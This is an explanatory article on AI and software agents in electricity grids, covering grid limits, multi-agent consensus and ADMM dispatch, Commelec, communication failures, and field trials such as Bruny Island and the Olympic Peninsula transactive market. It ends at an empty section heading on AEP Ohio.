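# AI Agents in Electricity Grids: Multi-Agent Control, Agent-Based Energy Models and Their Reliability Risks

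## How a grid is kept within limits, and what a software agent can change

An electricity grid is the network of lines, transformers and switches that carries power from generators to consumers. The wires store almost no energy, so production has to match consumption from one second to the next, and grid operators spend much of their effort keeping a few physical quantities within narrow limits. They increasingly share that work with software agents, which are programs that observe part of the grid and choose actions towards a goal. A software agent may be a battery controller that exchanges offers with its neighbours, a control rule trained in a simulator, or a large language model that runs engineering tools. Researchers also use "agent" in a rather different sense, for the simulated households and firms in computer models of the energy system. What an agent can do to help or harm a grid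 depends on the limits and controls already in place.

### Frequency, voltage and line loading

Alternating current completes 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), describes each interconnected area as a single large machine, with all its generators turning in step. The machine speeds up when supply exceeds demand and slows down when supply falls short, and frequency rises or falls with its speed. Because the whole area shares one frequency, any connected device can detect an imbalance by measuring frequency at its own terminals, without a communication link.

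*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the European Commission's rulebook for transmission system operators, sets a narrow normal range for frequency in continental Europe, within 0.05 hertz (0.1 percent) of the nominal value. After the largest loss that operators plan for, frequency may briefly deviate by up to 0.8 hertz but must settle within 0.2 hertz of the nominal value. Operators then have 15 minutes to correct the imbalance.

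Voltage varies across a network, so it can be too high at one end of a street and fine at the other. Engineers usually state it per unit, as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.05 per unit is 5% above nominal. For the highest-voltage lines in continental Europe (300 to 400 kilovolts), the Commission's range is 0.90 to 1.05 per unit. Voltage depends on both active power, which does useful work, and reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the network and mainly affects voltage.

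Line loading is the simplest of the three. Current heats a conductor, and a hot overhead line expands and sags. Operators cannot choose which line power flows through, because it divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties. To reduce the load on one line, they have to change something elsewhere: which generators run, which switches are closed, or how a transformer is set.

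Equipment can fail without notice, so transmission operators follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to stay within limits even after losing any single element on a list of plausible failures. For example, if two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts, the operator may load the pair to only 100 megawatts in total, because if one line trips, the other must carry the whole flow. The operator may load them a little more if a quick remedy is available.

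The European Commission requires operators to simulate the failures on their list at least every 15 minutes. A system is in an "alert" state if every limit holds but one listed failure would break a limit that no available remedy could restore. It is in an emergency if a limit is broken, or if the control room loses its essential tools for more than 30 minutes, even when every line is working. The N-1 rule remains current practice. For example, SONI's *Operating Security Standards* (2026), which govern Northern Ireland's transmission system, include it as a separate criterion.

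The rule covers failures one at a time. The Commission classifies several simultaneous failures with a common cause separately, as an "exceptional contingency". Ten thousand devices failing together because they run the same faulty program would fall into that category, so the rule would not cover them.

### Transmission and distribution

Transmission is the high-voltage part of the grid, which moves bulk power over long distances. Distribution networks take power from it and deliver it to homes and businesses. *Cross-Atlantic Research Agenda for Scalable Grid Architectures and Distributed Flexibility* (2026) describes a typical American layout in which one substation lowers the voltage from 345 to 69 kilovolts, a second lowers it from 69 to 13.8, and feeders carry the power onward from there. A transmission network is a mesh with several routes between most points, but a feeder is more like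 a branch of a tree, so one broken cable can cut off a street's power until a crew or a switch restores it.

For most of the last century, power ran down that tree in one direction, and a distribution engineer could size the cables for the winter evening with the highest demand and leave them alone. *Wired for tomorrow* (2025), from the European industry association Eurelectric, contrasts those passive networks with modern ones in which power flows both ways. The change comes from distributed energy resources, which are small pieces of equipment on the distribution network, such as solar panels, batteries and car chargers, that can produce, store or shift power. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Low-voltage Network Visibility* (2025) counts more than 2.9 million solar systems and 130,000 batteries on a grid designed for a small number of generators. Distributed energy resources now supply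 over 10% of the energy that Australian distribution customers receive.

### The layers of control, from milliseconds to years

Suppose a large power station trips. If an electrical fault caused the trip, protection relays, which measure current and voltage, have already detected the fault and opened a circuit breaker within milliseconds, too fast for a person to be involved.

Frequency now starts to fall. The spinning mass of the remaining generators slows the fall by releasing some of its energy. This effect, called inertia, needs no controller. Solar panels and batteries have no such mass. They connect through inverters, electronic devices that can adjust their output, and an inverter can imitate inertia only if its software is designed to do so.

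Governors act next, adjusting each generator's output much as cruise control adjusts a car's engine. The adjustment is proportional to the frequency error, at a ratio called droop. With the 5% droop that NERC gives as typical, a frequency error of 5% (3 hertz on a 60-hertz system) would change output by the generator's full capacity, and smaller errors change it proportionally less. A fall of 0.06 hertz therefore raises output by 2% of capacity, or 10 megawatts for a 500-megawatt unit that has that much capacity to spare. These reserves must be fully active within 30 seconds in continental Europe and within 10 seconds in Great Britain. If they fall short, under-frequency relays cut off blocks of customers within seconds or less, also without human intervention.

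Governors stop the fall but leave frequency low. Bringing it back is the work of automatic generation control, a program in each control centre that computes an "area control error" at least every six seconds and sends generators signals to reduce it. Leaving out small corrections for metering and clock error, the formula is:

ACE = (actual net export − scheduled net export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

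B is a negative number, in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, that expresses the area's duty to support frequency. In an example from NERC, an area with B = −50 has bought 300 megawatts and is drawing 310, while frequency is 60.01 hertz. Its error is −10 + 5 = −5 megawatts, so it should generate 5 megawatts more. Although frequency is slightly high, the area's 10-megawatt shortfall is larger than the 5-megawatt reduction it would otherwise make to help lower frequency. This decentralised design long predates current AI. Each area acts on its own measurements and one shared signal, frequency, and their combined actions steady the grid.

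| Layer | Time | What acts | Does a person approve each action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | Relays and circuit breakers | No |
| Inertia and primary response | 0 to 60 seconds | Spinning mass, governors, inverters, load-shedding relays | No |
| Secondary control | 1 to 10 minutes | Automatic generation control, with dispatchers' adjustments | Mostly no |
| Tertiary control | 10 minutes to hours | Dispatchers who call on and rebuild reserves | Usually yes |
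| Markets | Hours to a day ahead | Trading between producers and retailers | In part: software matches the bids |
| Planning | Years | Network companies and regulators | Yes |

The times for inertia and for primary, secondary and tertiary control come from NERC. The fastest layers have run in closed loop for decades, meaning that the output of a program or device acts on equipment without a person approving each action. Grid automation therefore predates AI agents. The older automation is simple. A relay compares a reading with a threshold, and a governor multiplies an error by a constant, so engineers can write down in advance what each will do for any input. Newer software agents differ in how complicated their rules are and how far up the table they operate.

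Dispatchers can take many remedial actions. The European Commission's list includes changing transformer taps (which shift voltage in steps), switching lines, capacitors and reactors, ordering generators to raise or lower output, rescheduling maintenance and, as a last resort, cutting off customers. A home battery controller can change only the battery's active and reactive power and, if it can wait, the timing.

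### How operators see the grid

Control rooms monitor the grid through supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), a system that gathers readings from remote equipment and sends commands back. Most SCADA systems poll their measuring points in turn, every two to six seconds according to NERC, so the raw readings come from slightly different moments. Phasor measurement units share a common clock and are faster, reporting up to 120 times a second according to *Efficient Co-simulator Integration with Application to Smart Grids* (2026).

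Raw readings contain noise, gaps and the occasional broken meter. Two calculations turn them into something an operator can act on. A power flow starts from what each point produces and consumes, and gives the voltage at every point and the loading of every line. State estimation works the other way, from imperfect measurements to the condition of the grid that best explains them. The usual method is weighted least squares: choose the state x that minimises

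Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a reading, hᵢ(x) is what that meter would show if the state were x, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. Accurate meters thus count for more. *JuliaGrid* (2025), which presents open-source software for the task, sets out the usual sequence. The program first checks whether the readings are enough to fix a unique answer and fills any gap with "pseudo-measurements". It then computes the estimate, looks for readings that fit badly, throws those out, and computes again. Operators run their N-1 check from the result: remove one line from the model, solve the power flow, look for a broken limit, put the line back and remove the next.

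This works well when there are more readings than unknowns, because the extra readings make it possible to detect bad ones. Transmission networks have these extra readings, but *A Survey on State Estimation Techniques and Challenges in Smart Distribution Systems* (2018) describes distribution networks as generally under-determined, with fewer readings than unknowns. *Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids* (2021) likewise reports that without pseudo-measurements drawn from historical load data, distribution networks are not observable in the strict sense that transmission engineers use.

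A pseudo-measurement is an educated guess. *Enhancement of Distribution System State Estimation Using Pruned Physics-Aware Neural Networks* (2021) allows it an error of up to 50%, compared with 2% for a smart meter. If those figures are used as σ, the least-squares formula gives the meter reading 625 times the weight of the guess. Better guesses are possible. The estimator in *Contextual Robust State Estimation in Distribution Systems with Real-Time Unobservability* (2025) searches past data for the moments when live readings were most like the present ones, uses the loads from those moments, and allows for the chance that the similarity is misleading.

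Monitoring is thin for economic reasons. DSO Entity's *Smart Grid Indicators* (2024), a draft discussion paper from the body that represents Europe's distribution operators, cites the number of low-voltage lines and customers, the mix of old and new equipment, and the difficulty of justifying sensors that each cover so little of the grid. Historically, an American utility had instruments at the substation, a few more along the line, and monthly meter readings for billing. Eurelectric's *Bayernwerk* (2024), on a distribution company in Bavaria, Germany, reports that planners built low- and medium-voltage grids with virtually no means of observing or controlling them.

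Smart meters are changing this, but more slowly than the number installed would lead one to expect. In Australia 58% of customers have a smart meter, which relays data every five minutes. In New Zealand the Commerce Commission's *Visibility of Low Voltage Networks across Electricity Distribution Businesses* (2025) found that meters typically covered at least 90% of a network, among the companies that gave a figure, but that retailers and metering firms held most of the data. One distributor could use readings from 8% of its network, another from about 99%. A third received its half-hourly consumption data once a month, which is often enough for planning a cable but not for controlling an inverter. About half of the distributors had put monitoring devices on the low-voltage network. "Visibility" can also mean several things. In Britain, SSEN's *Network Visibility Strategy* (2024) promised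 complete visibility of power flows but planned monitors at 19% of the company's ground-mounted local substations, with smart-meter data and modelling to fill in much of the rest.

Smart meters also report too slowly for distribution state estimation. *Efficient Co-simulator Integration* puts the useful delay for this task at about one second and a smart meter's normal reporting interval at 15 minutes to an hour, so even the shortest interval is about 900 times too long.

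### A feeder with too much sun

A small example shows what these limits mean for a software agent. Let the voltage at the far end of a feeder be roughly

V ≈ 1.03 + 0.06P + 0.04Q

with everything per unit and an upper limit of 1.05. P is the active power that customers at the end send into the feeder, net of their own use, and Q is the reactive power they send. Negative values mean that they draw power. The numbers are illustrative and the straight line only approximates a true power flow, but the shape is right. The resistance of the cable sets the first coefficient and its reactance the second. The starting value of 1.03 reflects a common habit of setting the substation a little high, so that evening demand does not pull the far end too low. With P = −1, voltage is 0.97.

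On a sunny day, P rises to 0.5 and voltage to 1.03 + 0.03 = 1.06, which is over the limit. Cutting solar output by a third, to P = 0.33, would bring voltage down to 1.05. Alternatively, the inverter can absorb reactive power. With Q = −0.3, voltage falls to 1.06 − 0.012 = 1.048, and customers lose no solar output.

An inverter also has a limit on its combined active and reactive power, √(P² + Q²), and this setting requires 0.58. At full sun, an inverter rated for exactly 0.5 has no capacity left for reactive power. Its best setting is P = 0.46 and Q = −0.19, which just meets the voltage limit and gives up about 8% of the solar power. Even with one feeder and one inverter, a good decision has to balance active and reactive power within both the voltage limit and the equipment limit.

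Suppose a control centre chooses Q remotely, having calculated P = 0.5 by subtracting 0.2 of household demand from 0.7 of solar output. If the 0.2 was a pseudo-measurement and true demand is only 0.1, P is actually 0.6. The setting that should have given a voltage of 1.048 then gives 1.054, which is over the limit even though the arithmetic was right. An inverter choosing Q on site would avoid this error because it measures its own voltage.

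### Why engineers turned to many local decision-makers

The main argument for local control is that the information needed to correct a voltage is available immediately where the problem occurs, while the control centre may not receive it for 15 minutes or until the next month. Local controllers also keep working when a communication link fails, which can easily leave the centre unable to observe a distribution network. A dispatcher can telephone forty power stations, but not the owners of 2.9 million rooftops. These owners bought batteries for their own reasons and may not want the network company to run them.

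Local control can fail in a different way on the same feeder. Suppose an inverter absorbs 0.3 of reactive power when voltage goes above 1.05 and stops when it drops below 1.04. Alone, it brings voltage down from 1.06 to 1.048 and keeps it there. If two such inverters are at the end of the feeder, with the same total solar output, both react to 1.06 at once. Together they absorb 0.6, and voltage drops to 1.036. Both then stop, voltage returns to 1.06, and the cycle repeats for as long as the sun shines. Each inverter also can't detect from its own voltage whether a transformer up the line is overloaded.

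Engineers therefore usually look for arrangements between full central control and isolated devices, in which devices act on local readings but share just enough information to avoid working against each other, as areas do with the control error above. A company may also combine many small devices into a virtual power plant and operate them as one. The Australian Energy Regulator notes that policymakers are considering a body to plan and dispatch distributed resources, which would return some decisions to central control. Better metering strengthens the case for such a body but probably won't settle it, because a passing cloud can change solar output faster than five-minute readings can track.

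### Four things called agents

In the literature on electricity, "agent" has at least four meanings, and the feeder is a convenient place to tell them apart.

Negotiating controllers are programs, one per device or area, that exchange messages until they settle on what each will do. On the feeder, the two inverters' controllers would exchange numbers and set each inverter to absorb 0.15. Engineers write the rules of the exchange by hand.

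A learned controller is a control rule produced by training, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself towards those that score well. The trained rule might use voltage and solar output to set a value for Q. Nobody wrote the rule by hand, and its behaviour in conditions the simulator didn't include is unknown until someone tests it.

A language-model agent is a large language model that plans steps and calls tools such as power-flow solvers. An engineer might ask it how much more solar the feeder can take, and it would set up the cases, run the solver and write up an answer. It is far too slow for the top rows of the table but suits the work of dispatchers and planners. When a person reads its output before any action is taken, the agent affects the grid through that person's decisions.

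These categories overlap. Multi-agent control is any arrangement in which several software agents control real equipment, each with its own information and making its own decisions. The term covers several learned controllers on one feeder as well as controllers that negotiate.

An agent-based model simulates the decisions of many people or firms to show how a system behaves as a whole, but it does not control the grid. It might simulate 5,000 households that buy solar panels when their neighbours do and the price is right, and forecast that P on this feeder will reach 0.9 in ten years. A bad setting from a controller affects the voltage within seconds, so an instrument or a customer complaint can reveal it. If a planner trusts a bad forecast, the network company buries the wrong cable, and the error may go unnoticed for a decade.

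## Controllers that agree on a dispatch by exchanging messages

A dispatch sets how much each generator, battery or flexible load will produce or consume. Traditionally, a control centre works it out and sends instructions. In the 2000s, engineers began to propose that the controllers on the equipment could work it out among themselves. *Multi-agent systems for power engineering applications* (McArthur, Davidson and colleagues, 2007) examined the idea for a working group of the IEEE, the electrical engineers' professional body.

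The early designs were fairly limited. *A Composable Method for Real-Time Control of Active Distribution Networks* (Bernstein, Reyes-Chamorro and colleagues, 2014) reviewed several designs for microgrids, which are small networks that can run on their own. Some minimised running costs but ignored voltage and line limits. Another shed load quickly after a fault to keep the microgrid running. *Practical applications of multi-agent systems in electric power systems* (2012) reviewed the systems that had been demonstrated and the design problems that still hindered widespread use.

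Central control has other drawbacks besides slow and patchy measurements. *Distributed Optimal Power Flow Algorithms over Time-Varying Communication Networks* (2019) points to the communication overhead of gathering data from so many small devices. A central optimiser also needs an accurate network model, and Lagos, Eichman and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *Consensus-based Economic Dispatch for Self-organized Local Energy Communities*, note that even the distribution company often lacks one.

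### Finding a common marginal cost

Suppose three units have to supply 300 megawatts. Their marginal costs, meaning the cost of one more megawatt-hour, rise with output P:

- Unit 1: 20 + 0.2P
- Unit 2: 25 + 0.1P
- Unit 3: 30 + 0.1P

If one unit's marginal cost is 40 and another's is 35, moving a megawatt from the first to the second saves 5 an hour. Such savings remain possible until all marginal costs are equal, except for units at their maximum or minimum output. If the common marginal cost is λ, the outputs are 5(λ − 20), 10(λ − 25) and 10(λ − 30), which add up to 300 when λ = 38. The cheapest dispatch is therefore 90, 130 and 80 megawatts.

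A control centre that knew all three cost curves could solve this in one line. The consensus method gets the same answer without anyone collecting the curves. Each unit i keeps an estimate λᵢ of the common value and a running estimate dᵢ of the shortfall, which starts as its local demand minus its own output. In every round it exchanges both numbers with its neighbours and updates them:

1. λᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼλⱼ + εdᵢ
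2. Pᵢ ← the output at which unit i's marginal cost equals λᵢ
3. dᵢ ← Σⱼ wᵢⱼdⱼ − (the change in Pᵢ)

The weights wᵢⱼ average a unit's own number with its neighbours', which pulls the estimates together. The εdᵢ term, where ε is the step size, raises the estimates when supply is short and lowers them when there is too much. Step 3 subtracts what the unit has just added, so the dᵢ always sum to the true shortfall even though no unit knows the total.

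The units are now arranged in a line, so unit 2 exchanges messages with both of the others, but units 1 and 3 exchange none with each other. Each unit gives each neighbour's number a weight of 1/3 and its own number the remaining weight. Each site has 100 megawatts of demand, each unit starts by producing 100 megawatts, and ε is 0.02.

| Round | λ₁ | λ₂ | λ₃ | Total output (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
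| Start | 40.00 | 35.00 | 40.00 | 300.0 |
| 1 | 38.33 | 38.33 | 38.33 | 308.3 |
| 2 | 38.50 | 37.67 | 38.67 | 305.8 |
| 6 | 38.07 | 38.10 | 38.23 | 303.6 |
| Limit | 38.00 | 38.00 | 38.00 | 300.0 |

This method works only if the communication network is connected, so that information from any unit can eventually reach every other. The weights each unit applies to the numbers it averages must add up to 1, or the units would not stay in agreement. The weights that all units, including itself, apply to any one unit's numbers must also add up to 1, or averaging would change the total shortfall. Costs must be convex, meaning that marginal cost never falls as output rises.

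The step must also be small enough for the estimates to settle. With ε = 0.1 in the same example, unit 2's estimate runs 38.3, 35.0, 41.1, 32.2, and the swings keep growing. *A Novel Consensus-based Distributed Algorithm for Economic Dispatch* (2017) shows that the speed of convergence depends on the step and on how strongly output responds to λ. Once the estimates roughly agree, these two determine a fixed factor that multiplies the shortfall each round. In the example the factor is 1 − 25ε/3, or 0.83 for ε = 0.02. Units with flat cost curves respond more strongly, so they need a smaller step.

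Convergence can also take longer as the number of units grows. *On the geometric convergence rate of distributed economic dispatch/demand response* (2016) proves an upper bound on convergence time that grows with the fourth power of the number of units, so doubling the units multiplies the bound by 16. This bound is for the worst case over networks whose links keep changing, and typical cases should be much faster.

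### Losing a unit, and the fallback that needs no messages

If unit 3 fails, the other two have to meet the whole 300 megawatts, so the common value has to rise to 43.3 and their outputs to 116.7 and 183.3. The three update steps would not make this change on their own, because all the shortfall estimates were zero just before the failure and the steps would leave them at zero. Units 1 and 2 would stay at a common value of 38 and keep producing 220 megawatts. The missing 80 has to enter the calculation from another source, such as a meter or a neighbour that has stored unit 3's last output. The method in *Initialization-free distributed coordination for economic dispatch under varying loads and generator commitment* (Cherukuri and Cortés, 2014) continually estimates the mismatch and provably reaches the cheapest dispatch from any starting allocation. It also handles units that leave and rejoin.

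Even with the shortfall entered at once, the two remaining units need nearly thirty rounds to bring it below 1 megawatt at ε = 0.02, which is too slow for the grid. If the three units belong to a microgrid connected to the main grid, the missing power flows in through that connection. *Distributed Economic Dispatch for Energy Internet Based on Multi-Agent Consensus Control* (2018) builds this into its method. While the connection is closed, the units adopt the main grid's price as their common value and the main grid covers any mismatch.

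On an isolated microgrid, inertia covers the shortfall first, followed by droop control. If units 1 and 2 are each rated at 200 megawatts, with 5% droop on a 50-hertz system, the missing 80 megawatts is 20% of their combined capacity. Frequency therefore settles 0.5 hertz lower, and each unit adds 40 megawatts, bringing their outputs to 130 and 170 megawatts.

Droop control meets demand without any messages between the units, but it leaves a frequency error ten times the normal European range and a slightly expensive dispatch. Moving 13.3 megawatts from unit 1 to unit 2 would save about 27 an hour out of an hourly cost of roughly 10,000, so the economic loss in this example is about 0.3% if messages stop altogether. The frequency error is more serious, and it is the reason for a second layer of control. In the ten-generator microgrid of *Cyberattack Detection in Virtualized Microgrids Using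 LightGBM and Knowledge-Distilled Classifiers* (2026), each generator runs droop locally, and a consensus controller above it uses messages to bring voltage and frequency back to their nominal values.

### Bringing in the limits of the network

The consensus rule balances supply and demand but takes no account of voltage or line loading. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) can handle both. It splits a large optimisation into small private problems and one shared problem, and repeats three steps:

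1. Each device chooses the output x that minimises its own cost, minus a payment rx, plus a penalty (ρ/2)(x − z)² for departing from its current target z.
2. A program that holds the network's limits collects the proposals and sets new targets, choosing the permitted values closest to x − r/ρ.
3. Each payment rate r changes by ρ(z − x), so it rises for a device that offered less than its target.

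For example, two home batteries must supply 6 kilowatts between them to keep a cable within its rating. Wear gives the first a marginal cost of x and the second 2x. With ρ = 1, targets of 3 each and no payment, they offer 1.5 and 1. They are 3.5 short, so the targets become 3.25 and 2.75 and the payment rate 1.75. Next they offer 2.5 and 1.5, and the rate goes to 2.75. The offers settle at 4 and 2 with a rate of 4, where the marginal costs are equal and the cable is within its rating. Neither battery has revealed its cost curve. (The rate is only a device for reaching agreement; sending customers a real price and letting them respond is a different method.)

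Step 2 still needs a coordinator with a path to every device and a model of the network, and researchers have tried to weaken both requirements. *Distributed Constraint-Coupled Optimization* (Messilem, Carnevale and Carli, 2025) combines ADMM with consensus averaging for robustness. Lagos and colleagues replace the network model with a fitted linear formula that predicts each point's voltage from measured power and voltage. Two controllers exchange messages only if one's power noticeably affects the other's voltage. Each controller's optimisation includes a penalty for pushing a neighbour's voltage outside 0.95 to 1.05 per unit.

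They simulated this on a standard 33-point test network under deliberately harsh conditions, allowing the method up to 2,000 rounds to settle. The share of voltage readings outside the limits fell from 30% to under 3%, at a cost within 1% of what a central optimiser with full knowledge would achieve. That is a good result for controllers with no map of the network. However, the penalty discourages violations without forbidding them, and a grid operator would not accept 3%. Their optimality theorem also covers only the points where the method settles, and does not show that it always does.

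### Commelec and explicit setpoints

Commelec, the framework that Bernstein and colleagues developed at the Swiss university EPFL, is built around orders for definite amounts of power. They objected to using frequency as the main signal because the reserves behind it have to grow with the forecast errors of wind and solar. In Commelec a "grid agent" controls a network and a "resource agent" controls a battery, solar plant or load. Every 100 milliseconds each resource agent sends its grid agent three things:

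- the range of active and reactive power that it is willing to deliver next
- a "virtual cost" for each point in that range, which expresses preference and not money, so a nearly full battery gives discharging a negative cost
- a "belief function", which lists everything that might actually happen if the grid agent requests a given setpoint

The grid agent combines these with its own estimate of the grid's condition, computes a setpoint for each resource and sends it. The resource carries it out if it can and replies with a new advertisement, which also serves as confirmation.

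The belief function addresses the sunny feeder problem, where a wrong guess about household demand put voltage over the limit. If the load's agent had advertised a range of 0.1 to 0.2, the grid agent could have planned for the worse case and asked for reactive power of −0.4 instead of −0.3, which keeps voltage at or below 1.05 either way. The drawback is that the inverter usually absorbs more reactive power than it needs to. If the advertised range is too narrow, voltage is no longer guaranteed to stay within the limit.

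A grid agent can also advertise its entire network to a higher-level agent in the same format, as if the network were a single device. This is meant to let the design scale, because the higher-level agent doesn't need data on individual batteries. But the design is hierarchical, so each local network depends on its grid agent in a way that units in a consensus scheme don't depend on any one neighbour.

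### Delays, lost messages and wrong values

Delay makes a controller correct an imbalance that has already changed, so it can overshoot. In simulations by Doostmohammadian and Pequito (2025), in *Distributed Allocation and Resource Scheduling Algorithms Resilient to Link Failure*, their method with a step size of 2 converged when messages arrived up to two rounds late, but not when the maximum delay was four or six rounds. With a step size of 0.5, it converged in all three cases, but more slowly. The largest step size their proof allows is proportional to 1/(T + τ + 1), where τ is the longest delay in rounds and T is the number of rounds within which a broken network reconnects. Designers therefore have to set the step size for the longest delay they expect and accept slower convergence even when delays are shorter.

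A lost message can do more harm than a late one if the software handles it badly. Suppose the link between units 2 and 3 fails when all estimates are 38. If unit 2 leaves out the missing number, its weights add to only 2/3, its estimate drops to 25.3 and it cuts its output from 130 to 3 megawatts. Unit 2 can avoid this by giving the missing weight to its own estimate, as long as unit 3 does the same.

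Doostmohammadian and Pequito avoid the issue by having neighbouring units trade output. Each unit compares marginal costs with a neighbour, and the cheaper one takes over some production from the more expensive one. If the three units start at 100 megawatts each and trade 2 megawatts per unit of cost difference, their outputs become 90, 120 and 90, then 88, 126 and 86. The total is 300 in every round, so operators can stop the process at any time, whereas the ordinary rule overshot by 8 megawatts before converging. A lost message means one fewer trade. In simulation, the method still converged when each link failed 92% of the time, even though the network was disconnected most of the time.

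The same property becomes a weakness when a unit fails, because trading preserves the total it started with. After the loss of unit 3, the others would still divide 220 megawatts correctly among themselves. The simulation also treated link failures as independent, but one broken mobile mast can cut communication for a whole street.

If communication splits for longer, each part balances itself. Suppose unit 3 stops exchanging messages with the other two units but stays connected to them by wire, and demand at its site rises by 30 megawatts. It meets the rise alone at a marginal cost of 41, which is tolerable, although the three together could have met it at 39.2. But if unit 3 can produce only 100 megawatts, it falls 10 short, and the other two receive no message about the shortfall. Droop control then has to make up the difference. If the wires have split in the same place as the communication,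 each part needs to balance separately.

Averaging does not protect against false numbers. If unit 3 reports 80 megawatts but produces 50, the estimates still sum to zero while the grid is 30 megawatts short. Only a physical measurement, such as frequency or the flow through the main connection, would reveal the shortfall. A unit can also send false values for profit, without any fault or attack. If units receive the common value as their price, unit 3 can act as though its marginal cost were 34 + 0.1P. The messages will look normal, but the common value rises to 39.6 and unit 3's output falls to 56 megawatts. Its profit rises from 320 to about 381 an hour, while the total cost of supply rises by 48.

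Researchers have proposed defences against deliberately falsified messages. *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Defense Framework for DC Microgrids* (2025) proposes a controller to withstand false data that grow exponentially. The 2026 cyberattack study instead trains classifiers to detect attacks. It also traces how the inverters' inner control loops, though not attacked themselves, turn a corrupted correction into real disturbances of voltage and current. A device that acts on a false message can therefore disturb the grid, even though droop control keeps working when messages are lost.

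### Tests on hardware and on a live network

*Quantification and Regulation of Energy Reserves for Distributed Frequency and Voltage Control* (2026) ran its control software on small physical processors connected to a real-time simulator of the microgrid. The inverters used droop plus averaging with their neighbours. When load jumped by 500 kilowatts, they held frequency, shared the load and evened out their remaining energy reserves. Reactive power reserves were harder to even out, because equalising them fully meant giving up voltage regulation. Tests of this kind catch timing errors that don't show up in a desktop simulation, but the wires and customers are still simulated.

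The undersea cable that supplies Bruny Island in Tasmania becomes congested at holiday peaks, so the network company starts a diesel generator. In *Network-Aware Coordination of Residential Distributed Energy Resources*, Scott, Gordon and colleagues (2019) used ADMM to coordinate 31 home batteries there, repeatedly updating a forward plan as conditions changed. To their knowledge, it was the first report of the method solving a significant network problem in live operation. The batteries could meet 10% of peak demand, and diesel use fell by 34% over seven peaks.

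Much of that saving would probably have come from simply having batteries on the island. A comparison with the same batteries acting independently is a better measure of the coordination, and Scott and colleagues estimate that it reduced total costs by 13% on that basis. ARENA, the Australian government agency that funded the trial, adds that the algorithm also did significantly better in detailed simulations than manual dispatch by the network company. Scott and colleagues' simulations suggest a 74% cut in diesel use with 100 batteries.

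The software worked in its first full-scale test. ARENA's *ANU CONSORT Project Update 3* (2018) records no outages over the Easter weekend of 2018 and a saving of roughly 30% in diesel costs. The main lesson was the need for better forecasts. According to ARENA, the 34 batteries eventually installed could deliver 127.8 kilowatts and store 333 kilowatt-hours, enough for 2.6 hours at full power. If the forecast puts the evening peak too early, the controllers can still agree on a plan that leaves the batteries empty when demand on the cable peaks.

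## Coordinating flexible demand through prices

Transactive energy coordinates electrical equipment through a local market. Software in each building offers to buy power for the next few minutes, the market sets a price at which demand fits the available supply, and equipment runs or waits according to that price. The price can appear on a customer's bill, unlike the payment rates in ADMM. The method suits equipment with flexible timing, such as air conditioners, which can pause because a house stays cool for a while.

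### From a room's temperature to a bid

Hammerstrom, Ambrosio and colleagues (2007), in *Pacific Northwest GridWise™ Testbed Demonstration Projects*, give a bidding rule for thermostats. For a room that needs cooling, it is:

bid = A + cσ(T − T₀) / (Tₘₐₓ − T₀)

T is the room's temperature, T₀ is the temperature the resident wants, and Tₘₐₓ is the highest temperature the resident's comfort setting allows. A and σ are the average and standard deviation of the market price over the last 24 hours, and c is larger for residents who prefer comfort to savings. Residents choose only a temperature and a named comfort setting, and the software supplies the other values.

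Suppose the price has averaged $50 per megawatt-hour with a standard deviation of $10, the resident wants 24°C and will accept up to 27°C, and c is 2. When the room reaches 25.5°C, the thermostat bids 50 + 2 × 10 × 1.5/3 = $60.

Every five minutes, a central computer sorts the bids from highest to lowest. Lights, refrigerators and other loads that can't wait count as bids of $9,999, which is effectively infinite. Suppose these loads need 496 kilowatts on a feeder with a limit of 500, and three air conditioners of 2 kilowatts each bid $70, $60 and $52. Only two of them fit, and any price between $52 and $60 will exclude the third. If the market settles on $55, each thermostat then uses the rule in reverse to find a new target temperature:

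target = T₀ + (price − A)(Tₘₐₓ − T₀) / (cσ)

At $55 the target is 24.75°C, so the air conditioner in the 25.5°C room runs. At $70 the target would be 27°C, and the air conditioner would wait. The house that lost the auction keeps warming and its bid rises, while the bids of the two cooler houses fall, so the air conditioners take turns. When the feeder has spare capacity, the local price is the wholesale price.

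### The Olympic Peninsula experiment

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested this market in Washington State and Oregon from early 2006 to March 2007. It recruited 112 homes and divided them about equally among a fixed price, a time-of-use price (higher during set peak hours), the real-time auction price and a control group. Only about thirty homes faced the auction price. Municipal water pumps, two diesel backup generators, a small gas turbine and some simulated generators also took part.

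The equipment was on more than one feeder, but the researchers ran the market as if it were all on one, with a limit they set at 1,500, then 500, then 750 kilowatts. Participants' ordinary bills did not change. Each participant received a cash account, from which the project deducted the cost of their electricity, and kept what was left.

In more than 100,000 auctions, imported power exceeded the limit once, by 20 kilowatts. Hammerstrom and colleagues used the bids to estimate what the equipment would have consumed at an average price. Compared with that estimate, flexible demand cut peak load by about 5% under the 750-kilowatt limit and up to 20% under the 500-kilowatt limit. With the generators included, peak flow through the feeder fell by an average of 19% and 30%, respectively, so the generators probably provided much of the reduction.

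Missing readings make the near-perfect record less reliable. Data links to the real-time homes delivered only 67% of the expected readings, and the market left out any meter that had not reported in the previous five minutes, even though a real cable would have carried that load too.

The thermostats had no price forecast, but they still moved heating into the early morning, when power was cheap. This increased total energy use. Under the 500-kilowatt limit, heating and cooling in the real-time homes used 14.2 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with an estimated 12.2 without the price response. Some residents complained that their heaters were warming the house above the chosen temperature in the middle of winter nights.

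The response was weakest during a cold spell in early December, when it was most needed on the feeder. Few homes were warm enough to postpone heating, so load stayed close to what it would have been without the market. When the researchers raised the limit at the end of that week, homes made up the heating they had postponed, and load ran above its estimated normal level for nearly half a day.

A simpler time-of-use tariff, with a peak price more than five times the off-peak price, also did well. The group on this tariff cut its household peaks the most and had the lowest peak-hour use in November and early December, when the auction's limit was tightest. With around thirty homes in each group, some of the difference may come from which homes were in each one. But time-of-use pricing made load jump abruptly at the start and end of the peak period, which the auction avoided.

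A larger project followed in 2010, using transactive control across 11 utilities in five states, according to *A compilation of success stories* by BPA, the federal agency that sells and transmits power in the region.

### AEP Ohio's real-time market

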